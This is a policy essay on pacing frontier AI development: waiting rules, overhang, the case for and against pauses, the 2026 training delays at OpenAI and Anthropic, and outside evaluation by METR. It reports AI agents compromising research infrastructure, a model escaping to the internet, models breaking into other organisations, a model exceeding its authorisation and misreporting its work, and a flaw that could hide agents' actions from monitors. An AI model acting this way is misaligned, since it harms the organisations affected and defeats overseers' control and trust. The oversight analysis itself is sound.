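The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's model from one that nobody can stop. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, and he adds that six may be a gross overestimate.

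His figure of 84 days is too high because it assumes, as he partly concedes, that no progress happens during the wait. Anthropic's researchers can keep using older models. If a new model would make research a times as fast as the older ones do, Anthropic loses only d × (1 − 1/a) days of progress during a wait of d days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Even if Anthropic gave up all AI help for 14 days, it would therefore lose only about a week of progress, and it would lose less by giving up only the newest model. For a 90-day wait, the upper bound is about 45 days.

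The rule might matter more later. By the same formula, if a new model made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would delay research by 81 days. The wait also limits how often a model can build its successor. A 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, however fast the machines work, while a 14-day wait allows 26. Fist and Khan can't rule out that automated research would bring weekly or even daily jumps in capability as large as Claude Mythos, whose skill at cyberattacks alarmed governments in 2026. In that situation, a 90-day wait would slow progress substantially, while a two-week wait would do little. Häggström is therefore right about Anthropic's present rule, but his objection has much less force against the one Amodei wants in law.

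The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter rule, under which developers could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. If time horizons double every four months, those models would have horizons just over a fifth as long as the newest ones. The public would probably get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, the reverse of the usual order. The rule would do little to slow developers if AI turned out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt the danger have less reason to oppose it.

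All such rules need a definition of a new model. Amodei's legal version covers models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer might train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, without triggering the rule. The exemption for safety work is the best feature of the 14-day rule, because it gives safety researchers a head start with the new model. But safety work needs a definition too, since a tool that catches a model's mistakes can also help to train a model that makes fewer. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and would have companies publish their safety work so that they gain nothing by hiding capability research in it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic now decides for itself what counts as safety work.

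Anthropic could adopt the full 90 days immediately, but it has not offered to do so without its rivals. Häggström thinks this is indefensible in a company that might destroy the world. The difficulty for Amodei is that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If AI help came to matter as much as he expects, 90 days per generation could make Anthropic lose its place at the frontier and, as a result, its influence over other developers.

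### Catching up afterwards

A limit on one part of AI development doesn't stop the rest. Factories keep making better chips, companies keep building data centres and researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the limit ends, developers can use all of this at once, so progress can then be faster than it would have been without the limit. This accumulated potential is called an overhang, or a hardware overhang when it consists of chips.

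Suppose T is four months and a one-year delay ends. If developers recover none of the lost growth, capabilities stay lower by a factor of eight. If they quickly recover half of it, the lasting factor is 2.8, and if they recover 80%, it is 1.5. Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth, but it probably depends on what the limit covered. A waiting period leaves the chips in use, so little unused hardware should accumulate, while a ban on large training runs could leave a lot of it.

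The timing of the catch-up may matter more than its size. According to felipecalerof, safety work is most productive in a "critical window", when researchers can learn about a dangerous ability from models that are close to having it but do not yet have it. A six-month pause that ends before this window opens only postpones it, and if the catch-up happens inside the window, the window is shorter than it would have been without a pause. To gain useful time, a limit has to begin before the window and last through it, with capabilities rising slowly throughout.

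A slowdown becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. As the overhang grows, more companies and countries can afford to exceed the limit, and each would gain more by doing so. Slower progress counteracts this by reducing demand for chips and so, over several years, the pace at which chips improve. The existing shortage of computing power at AI companies also helps, because they might use whatever research gave up to serve customers.

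### What the time would be for

Amodei names four kinds of work that would use the extra time, which NDTV Profit summarises:

- Operational improvements would fix weak monitoring, leaky test environments and badly managed training data.
- Alignment research would try to keep models safe as they become more capable.
- Interpretability research would explain what happens inside a model when it behaves unexpectedly.
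- Better testing would look for problems that models can currently hide from evaluators.

Safety tasks need very different amounts of time. A company can repair a test environment in weeks. Interpretability researchers still understand only a small part of how current models work internally, and nobody can say whether another year would be enough. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that research alone could easily take decades to bring risk management to maturity. He recommended that companies adopt imperfect safety practices early and keep revising them. On that view, a few extra months would allow a few more rounds of revision, which would help but fall well short of a solution.

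There is little direct evidence that more time reduces risk. Anthropic says that delaying its next training run by six weeks helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues. This is the company's own count, and it gives little indication of how serious the issues were. Fist and Khan describe a more encouraging result from an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, with five to seven days for each. If that holds for other problems, a month of safety research with a strong model could accomplish much more than a month did in 2023. However, the problem had a score to improve, which much of alignment research lacks.

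People can also waste the time they gain from a limit. OpenAI had warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and extra months at the same level of attention might have changed nothing.

### The case against slowing

The most obvious drawback of a slowdown is that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The Institute for Progress lists faster economic growth, new technologies and new cures among the benefits at stake.

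A rough calculation shows how much a slowdown would have to lower the risk of catastrophe to justify that loss. Suppose advanced AI would bring the same benefit every year for 50 years, unless a catastrophe at the start prevented all of it. A one-year delay would give up 2% of the total benefit, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. The threshold is lower if the benefits last longer or if the catastrophe also destroys what people already have. On these numbers, somebody who puts the whole risk at 1% should oppose the delay, while somebody who puts it at 20% might well accept it. Even if the delay is worthwhile overall, people who die during that year would miss the benefits.

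Limits also differ in what they hold back. As felipecalerof points out, halting data centre construction would hold back harmless and useful systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Limits on research leave existing models in use. The Institute for Progress proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and encouraging companies that cross one to move resources into uses such as spreading existing capabilities more widely.

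Slowing might also be unnecessary. Fist and Khan, who favour preparing for it, admit that a shortage of compute or data, or diminishing returns to research, could keep growth at its current rate even as AI does more of the research. Progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, might not carry over to messier tasks. These are good reasons not to impose a severe limit now, but weaker reasons not to prepare one that takes effect only if research speeds up.

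Careless rivals are a harder problem, because a cap that binds only the leaders lets everyone else catch up. Hot Air argues that slowing the frontier is impossible because Chinese developers will not follow American rules. The AI Futures Project replies that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American discoveries. It estimates that China is four to eight months behind now, but would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped altogether. It adds that American security is too weak to keep out state spies, so racing ahead might give China stronger models sooner.

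That one-year estimate is a judgement about how much Chinese developers depend on copying. If it is right, the United States has more room to slow down on its own than its present lead suggests.

### The case for a full stop

Others think pacing is far too little. Häggström compares developing frontier AI to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the first essay, he wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. After reading the second, he changed that figure to 85. He argues that the driver goes over the edge at either speed, so the only sensible thing is to stop the car.

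The comparison to driving toward a cliff is persuasive if nobody can see the edge. It is less persuasive if a slower driver can see further, and Amodei and felipecalerof claim that a slowdown would help in this way by giving researchers time to study current models. felipecalerof accepts that a pause would be right in some cases, such as if harm appears suddenly, if no test gives a warning, or if the necessary preparation couldn't be finished in time even with slower development. Today's tests for loss of control are so poor that they might give no warning.

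Another argument for stopping is that nobody knows how to choose the right speed. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan for keeping AI under human control works only if somebody limits how fast AI improves, and that Barak has found no good way to choose or enforce that limit. Mowshowitz concludes that the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI at all. The AI Futures Project considers a stop the simplest limit to impose, since companies would spend all their compute on serving customers. It would use a stop temporarily, while better rules are prepared.

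Even the group's careful version of pacing leaves an alarming amount of risk. In its illustrative example, which is not a forecast, the probability of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% under regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China. The group translates the lower figure into a risk limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies, which would total 42% over 18 months. Anyone who believes such numbers has a strong reason to want an international stop, which the group thinks could gain years or even decades.

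Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the first reason doesn't apply to a pause that includes China, and asks Amodei to say whether he would want one. Mowshowitz also sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong about safety in time to stop.

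People also disagree about whether a careful company or country should stop even if nobody else does. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks it shouldn't. As Mowshowitz summarises his reasoning in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and without one the outcome may depend on having people who take alignment seriously inside the leading companies. If those people leave, the others carry on without them. Mowshowitz answers that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and that researchers who resign and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. Häggström agrees with Mowshowitz. Alexander objects only to stopping alone, and still supports campaigning for a pause that everyone joins.

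## What developers have held back on their own

No frontier developer has permanently stopped development, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training runs or models several times without any law requiring it. Most of these delays lasted weeks. The longest, on the public release of Anthropic's Mythos models, lasted about two months. Each company decided when to end its own delays.

### Promises with conditions

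Developers' restraint began as conditional promises. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-2 and ASL-3. Anthropic promised not to release a model without the safeguards for its level, and to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Other companies followed with their own frameworks.

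Anthropic has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy more than once. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having published those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The omission was fairly small, since Anthropic had by then set out broad capability thresholds for ASL-4. But Anthropic can change the policy on its own, so the policy doesn't bind it as a contract would.

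The February 2026 rewrite went much further and dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company defended the change by considering what happens if one developer pauses alone for safety. A weaker promise remains for times when Anthropic is ahead. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a piece of fiction on LessWrong about a future Anthropic, quotes Appendix A of the new policy, which requires the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up its lead.

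If so, the policy can require a pause no longer than the developer's lead, which among American developers is usually weeks or a few months. It requires no pause from a company in second place. In the story, Anthropic has a two-month lead and loses perhaps $2 billion of market value a day while it waits, so it probably tries the cheapest fixes first. The figures are invented, but a listed company would face the same pressure.

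OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, whose highest danger level is "Critical". In August 2026, the company found preliminary evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach that level for cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and tightened its controls, but still released the model in September, after a delay of a few weeks. By November it was releasing two more models that it rated Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

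### The cases of 2026

The table lists the year's main voluntary delays. It leaves out OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6, which the U.S. government had requested, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

| Company | What it held back | When | What came before | State as December began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of Mythos-class models | April to June | Model's skill at cyberattacks | Over |
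| OpenAI | Part of the training of its newest models | Two weeks from about 20 July | Hugging Face breach | Over |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The breach, and Astra's cyber skills | Over |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in summer | Break-ins by its own models | Over |
| OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October | A model's escape to the internet | Over |
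| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September | Model exceeded its instructions | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to at least January | No incident, says Anthropic | In force |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Since autumn | Weak detection of misuse | In force |

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause began on 20 July, when it shut down a computing service used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that some training later restarted under tighter security. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, stayed off for two weeks for the newest models OpenAI planned to release. The company used the time to improve the isolation of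 its test environments and extend its monitoring.

The public learned of this pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which is more accurate than the headline.

OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its *Path to Astra* explains that the company held back some large runs for future versions of Astra while it set higher standards for their training environment, then restarted the main one on 28 August. GPT-6 Astra came out six days later. OpenAI had built it with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that train AI models), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The longer hold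 could have delayed Astra's successors, but Astra reached its first customers less than seven weeks after OpenAI discovered the breach.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and halted any evaluation or other work in which they could use tools. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

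During the exercise, OpenAI's agents discovered previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

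OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns. A smaller model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, was out by late October, as Willison noted, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes drop a product over its behaviour, and that it may offer a replacement within weeks.

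### Anthropic's delays

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that collects charges against the company, says a group on Discord got into Mythos Preview on the first day. A timeline by The Next Web lists the sequence as part of a "paradox" in which Anthropic warns about its technology and then releases it anyway. That criticism is a little unfair, because a temporary restriction is meant to give safeguards and defenders time to catch up before release. It would be fairer to judge the June release by how much safeguards and defenses had improved since April.

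Anthropic paused some training in the summer. After the Hugging Face incident, it reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. For the tests, the models ran without their normal cyber safeguards, and in at least one case an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. It paused training on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

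Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave pretraining researchers security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, which is a better rule than a fixed date because it ties the end of the pause to finished work. Anthropic chose the criteria and judged whether its teams had met them.

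The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November affects pretraining, an earlier stage of development. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next generation of models in November but postponed it until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. It will continue if he isn't satisfied with progress on security and alignment by January.

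Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives the fullest account of what the company is doing in the meantime:

- It has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make it harder to steal their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- It is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write.
- It is improving its training data, and checking whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them.
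- After moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months, it is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

Amodei says the roughly 18,000 security issues Anthropic has fixed are typical of what AI tools are now finding across the industry. If so, the number is better evidence of how many flaws Anthropic's rivals may still have than of how insecure Anthropic was.

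Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The January run may therefore start with better methods than a November run would have, and make up part of the six weeks.

Two other measures concern finished models. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm, reach a higher standard. It has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, The Straits Times reports. Some coverage confused these measures with the pretraining delay, which made it sound as though the next model was ready. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, notes that Amodei presents all of the voluntary measures, including the 14-day waiting period, as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

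### Meta's delay

Meta's case is the hardest to judge. Zuckerberg attributed the Muse delay to safety and security concerns, but Muse had already broken into another company during a cybersecurity test. KTVU dates the incident to 5 August, and Meta blamed it on a misconfiguration. The delay may have been a precaution or a response to that failure, and his remark doesn't make clear which. He also had an obvious reason to mention the delay, since he was turning down a joint slowdown at the time.

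### What rivals did in the meantime

Developers kept releasing frontier models despite the delays. On 22 September, two days after the research model escaped at OpenAI, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. The pace increased in the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

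Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had planned to start its next pretraining run. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2. If Fable 5.2 went to the general public, as earlier Fable models did, the hold on general releases had been in place for at most three weeks when Amodei announced it.

Google also had reason for caution, having disclosed in September that Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that on 29 November Google DeepMind publicly credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap. The next day, Amodei published his essay asking for a legal limit on recursive self-improvement.

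When one company delays a model on its own, it holds the frontier back by the length of the delay or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. If Anthropic's next model would have stayed ahead of every rival for two months, a six-week delay holds the frontier back by six weeks. If a rival would have matched the model after 16 days, the time OpenAI took to overtake Google in 2025, the same delay holds the frontier back by only 16 days, because the rival's model arrives first. A delay by a company that is already behind has no effect on the frontier.

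The effect would be larger if rivals slowed down too, which the 2013 racing model predicts they will do if they believe a commitment. The autumn's releases give little sign that rivals slowed down, but developers had probably trained most of those models before November. A response to Anthropic's delay would show up in 2027 at the earliest.

A company that restricts work on one model can also shift its effort to others. When OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by about 59% in the following week. The number assigned to its other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the decline, according to Help Net Security. For the rise to offset more than half of the decline, Astra-class models must have started with no more than about 37% of the GPUs, so OpenAI's total use fell by less than 11%. Frontier progress could have slowed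 by more than that, since work on other models may contribute less to it.

The broader measurements show no slowdown either. Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed when METR assessed it, even though the company had paused some of its training in the summer. The effect of a few weeks of partial restraint would be hard to detect alongside such a large acceleration.

Neither company claims to have stopped. OpenAI writes in *Pacing our model development* that "The point is not to stop progress", and Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC that the company had called for pacing, not pausing. The summer pauses show how little one company can slow the field by pacing itself. They improved security at two developers, which was worth doing, but probably had no measurable effect on the field's speed.

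### Precaution or repair

The three training stops of July, summer and September came after models had broken into other organisations or escaped from their environments, so they don't show that a developer will accept a delay before something goes wrong. Stopping was still the right response, and companies in other industries have often done less.

The other delays look more like precautions. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach, and Axios thought OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to slow one of its own models over cyber concerns. With GPT-6.1 Astra, tests of the model's behaviour were enough to prompt the delay. But OpenAI made both decisions within weeks of an incident involving its other models, when managers were paying unusual attention to this kind of risk. Mythos Preview is the only case that came before the summer's public incidents.

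If Amodei's account is right, the pretraining delay is the most important precedent, because a company put off its next generation of models without a new incident or a failed test. It is also among the hardest to confirm. Outsiders can see that GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, but they can't see whether a training run was ready to start in November or whether a paused run actually stopped.

### What the delays cost

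OpenAI said its summer overhaul came at "great cost". Experts consulted by Fortune estimated that investigating the breach took $4 million to $15 million of computing. That estimate excludes engineering work and lost training time, but it is tiny for a company that was seeking money in November at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

Losing ground to rivals matters more to these companies than computing bills. Amodei has claimed that Anthropic probably gave up a large part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models. He also writes that setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, have led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Withholding the best available model for two months plausibly lost Anthropic some customers. But the company has given no figure for either loss, and the claim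 about its lead assumes that rivals would not have caught up anyway.

Scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't appear to have hurt OpenAI much against its competitors. The company says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. A company can accept a delay like this fairly easily if the next version is only weeks away.

The staff transfers are harder to dismiss as a minor sacrifice. Senior people who know how to build frontier models are scarce, and moving them to security slows capability work for as long as they stay there. Amodei says the first few dozen have moved indefinitely. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no real choice.

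### The public-relations charge

Critics attribute the November announcement to self-interest. One commenter quoted by Freedom Bunker says that Anthropic missed its schedule by six weeks, presented the delay as moral restraint, and then asked for a law that would make its competitors wait. Others point to the stock market. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened.

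The share price is weak evidence that the delay was fake. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown, but they could have raised the price even without the essay. The stock had also been volatile, falling below its offer price of $83 the week before. If investors did welcome the delay, that would show only that restraint can be good for business, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" requires.

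According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed in late October that the company had postponed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. If that is correct, Anthropic did not invent the delay after the listing to lift its share price. It told investors before they bought, in a document for which it is legally liable, and when news of a late product could have put them off. But the essay later presented this security measure, which investors already knew about, as a step towards pacing the whole frontier. That description may be generous even if the measure was real.

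The hold on releases fits the critics' account better. Anthropic released its newest models ten days before the listing and announced the hold after it. Freedom Bunker also says that the prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases as essential to staying at the frontier. A developer gives up little by holding releases for a short time just after a launch. The hold's value will become clearer if Anthropic maintains it while rivals release better models.

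Anthropic had critics to address as well as investors. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Shortly before that, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Because Anthropic recruits on its reputation for caution, it has good reason to answer such critics. That gives it a motive to seek publicity, but also to take measures that its own staff would recognise as real.

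A stock-market motive explains OpenAI's conduct less well. The company has put off its own listing until 2027, and it did not disclose its July pause until the pause was over. A company seeking praise for its restraint would probably have announced the pause sooner. The need to repair its systems after a serious breach is enough to explain the pause, although OpenAI was also raising money and had good reason to reassure investors.

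Given these facts, publicity alone doesn't explain the pretraining delay well, but Anthropic may simply have missed a deadline. A project can run late because its security isn't ready, and its managers can then call the delay prudence. The METR evaluators whom Anthropic has let into the company could help settle this by reporting whether the run could have started in November and what Anthropic finished before the run began.

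## What makes a voluntary promise hold

When a company could gain by breaking a promise, it will usually keep the promise only if it expects to lose more than it would gain. Suppose breaking the promise gains the company G, outsiders notice a breach with probability q, and they then impose a loss L. The promise holds if q × L is greater than G. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a side gained 5 points by racing while the other paused. If the other side had a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points to deter racing.

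Outside observers can make it more likely that a broken promise is detected, but the company's loss for breaking it has to come from staff, customers, investors, courts or regulators. A company can also drop a promise openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause. Detection is then certain, and only the size of the loss matters.

### Earlier pledges and the White House Accord

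Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, including outside testing of models and protection of model weights. By July 2024, sixteen companies had signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company against a rubric, based on what it had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had poor security or had good security and didn't disclose it.

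At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had specified the capabilities that would make it pause, and without that it is hard to show that a company has broken its promise. The scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic, for one, has since rewritten its framework.

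President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the newest joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it. NDTV Profit reports that the Accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its terms could make it easier to notice when a company breaks its own rules, but they don't limit how fast any company develops AI, and they state no penalty for ignoring them.

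### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic models its embedded evaluators on bank supervision. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, own none of its shares and don't depend on it financially.

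METR was the first to get this access. Six of its employees received company hardware, office space, and tools and systems broadly comparable to those Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

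Other evaluators get less. UA.News describes three tiers:

- At the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.
- METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October.

Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

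Three pieces of METR's work at Anthropic show that its publishing rights have changed considerably in a short time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the oldest terms. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under somewhat better terms, although the embedded team had already started.

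| Work at Anthropic | What METR could see | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Only the internal risk report | Anything, and it could veto publication. It redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | Internal data, and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information. It redacted most of the strongest evidence |
| Embedded team, since October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Narrow categories: customer data, legally privileged information, some details of model architecture |

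Under the newest terms, METR can also say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. METR's most similar work there is a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR says one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on it. Google and Meta have also given METR access, though more briefly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

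The present arrangement is weaker than the comparison with bank supervision suggests. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Krell thinks METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, and calls the arrangement a pilot. Bank examiners can also legally demand records, and their agencies can order a bank to change, while METR has only the access Anthropic chooses to give. Even with legal powers, supervisors sometimes see a problem and don't act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings against it when it failed in 2023.

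METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, who must usually keep their findings secret. It can publish.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the project began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether progress inside Anthropic had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon end it.

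METR measured progress by comparing how fast Anthropic's models improved on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index before and after October 2025. Their scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models affected this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. An earlier calculation in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 documentation gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who could see only public models might reasonably have concluded that little had changed apart from one jump with Mythos.

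METR had data on training compute and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement very uncertain. If 80% of a doubling comes from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI help. AI help would raise that to twice the old rate, a gain of about 1.7 times. The phrase "nearly twice as fast with AI help" therefore slightly overstates METR's estimate of AI's contribution.

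In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave much larger estimates, putting their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these answers very little weight because people put little effort into them and because one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If a programmer writes code 12 times as fast but still waits a week for an experiment to finish, the project may hardly speed up. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet make the main advances by itself.

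METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

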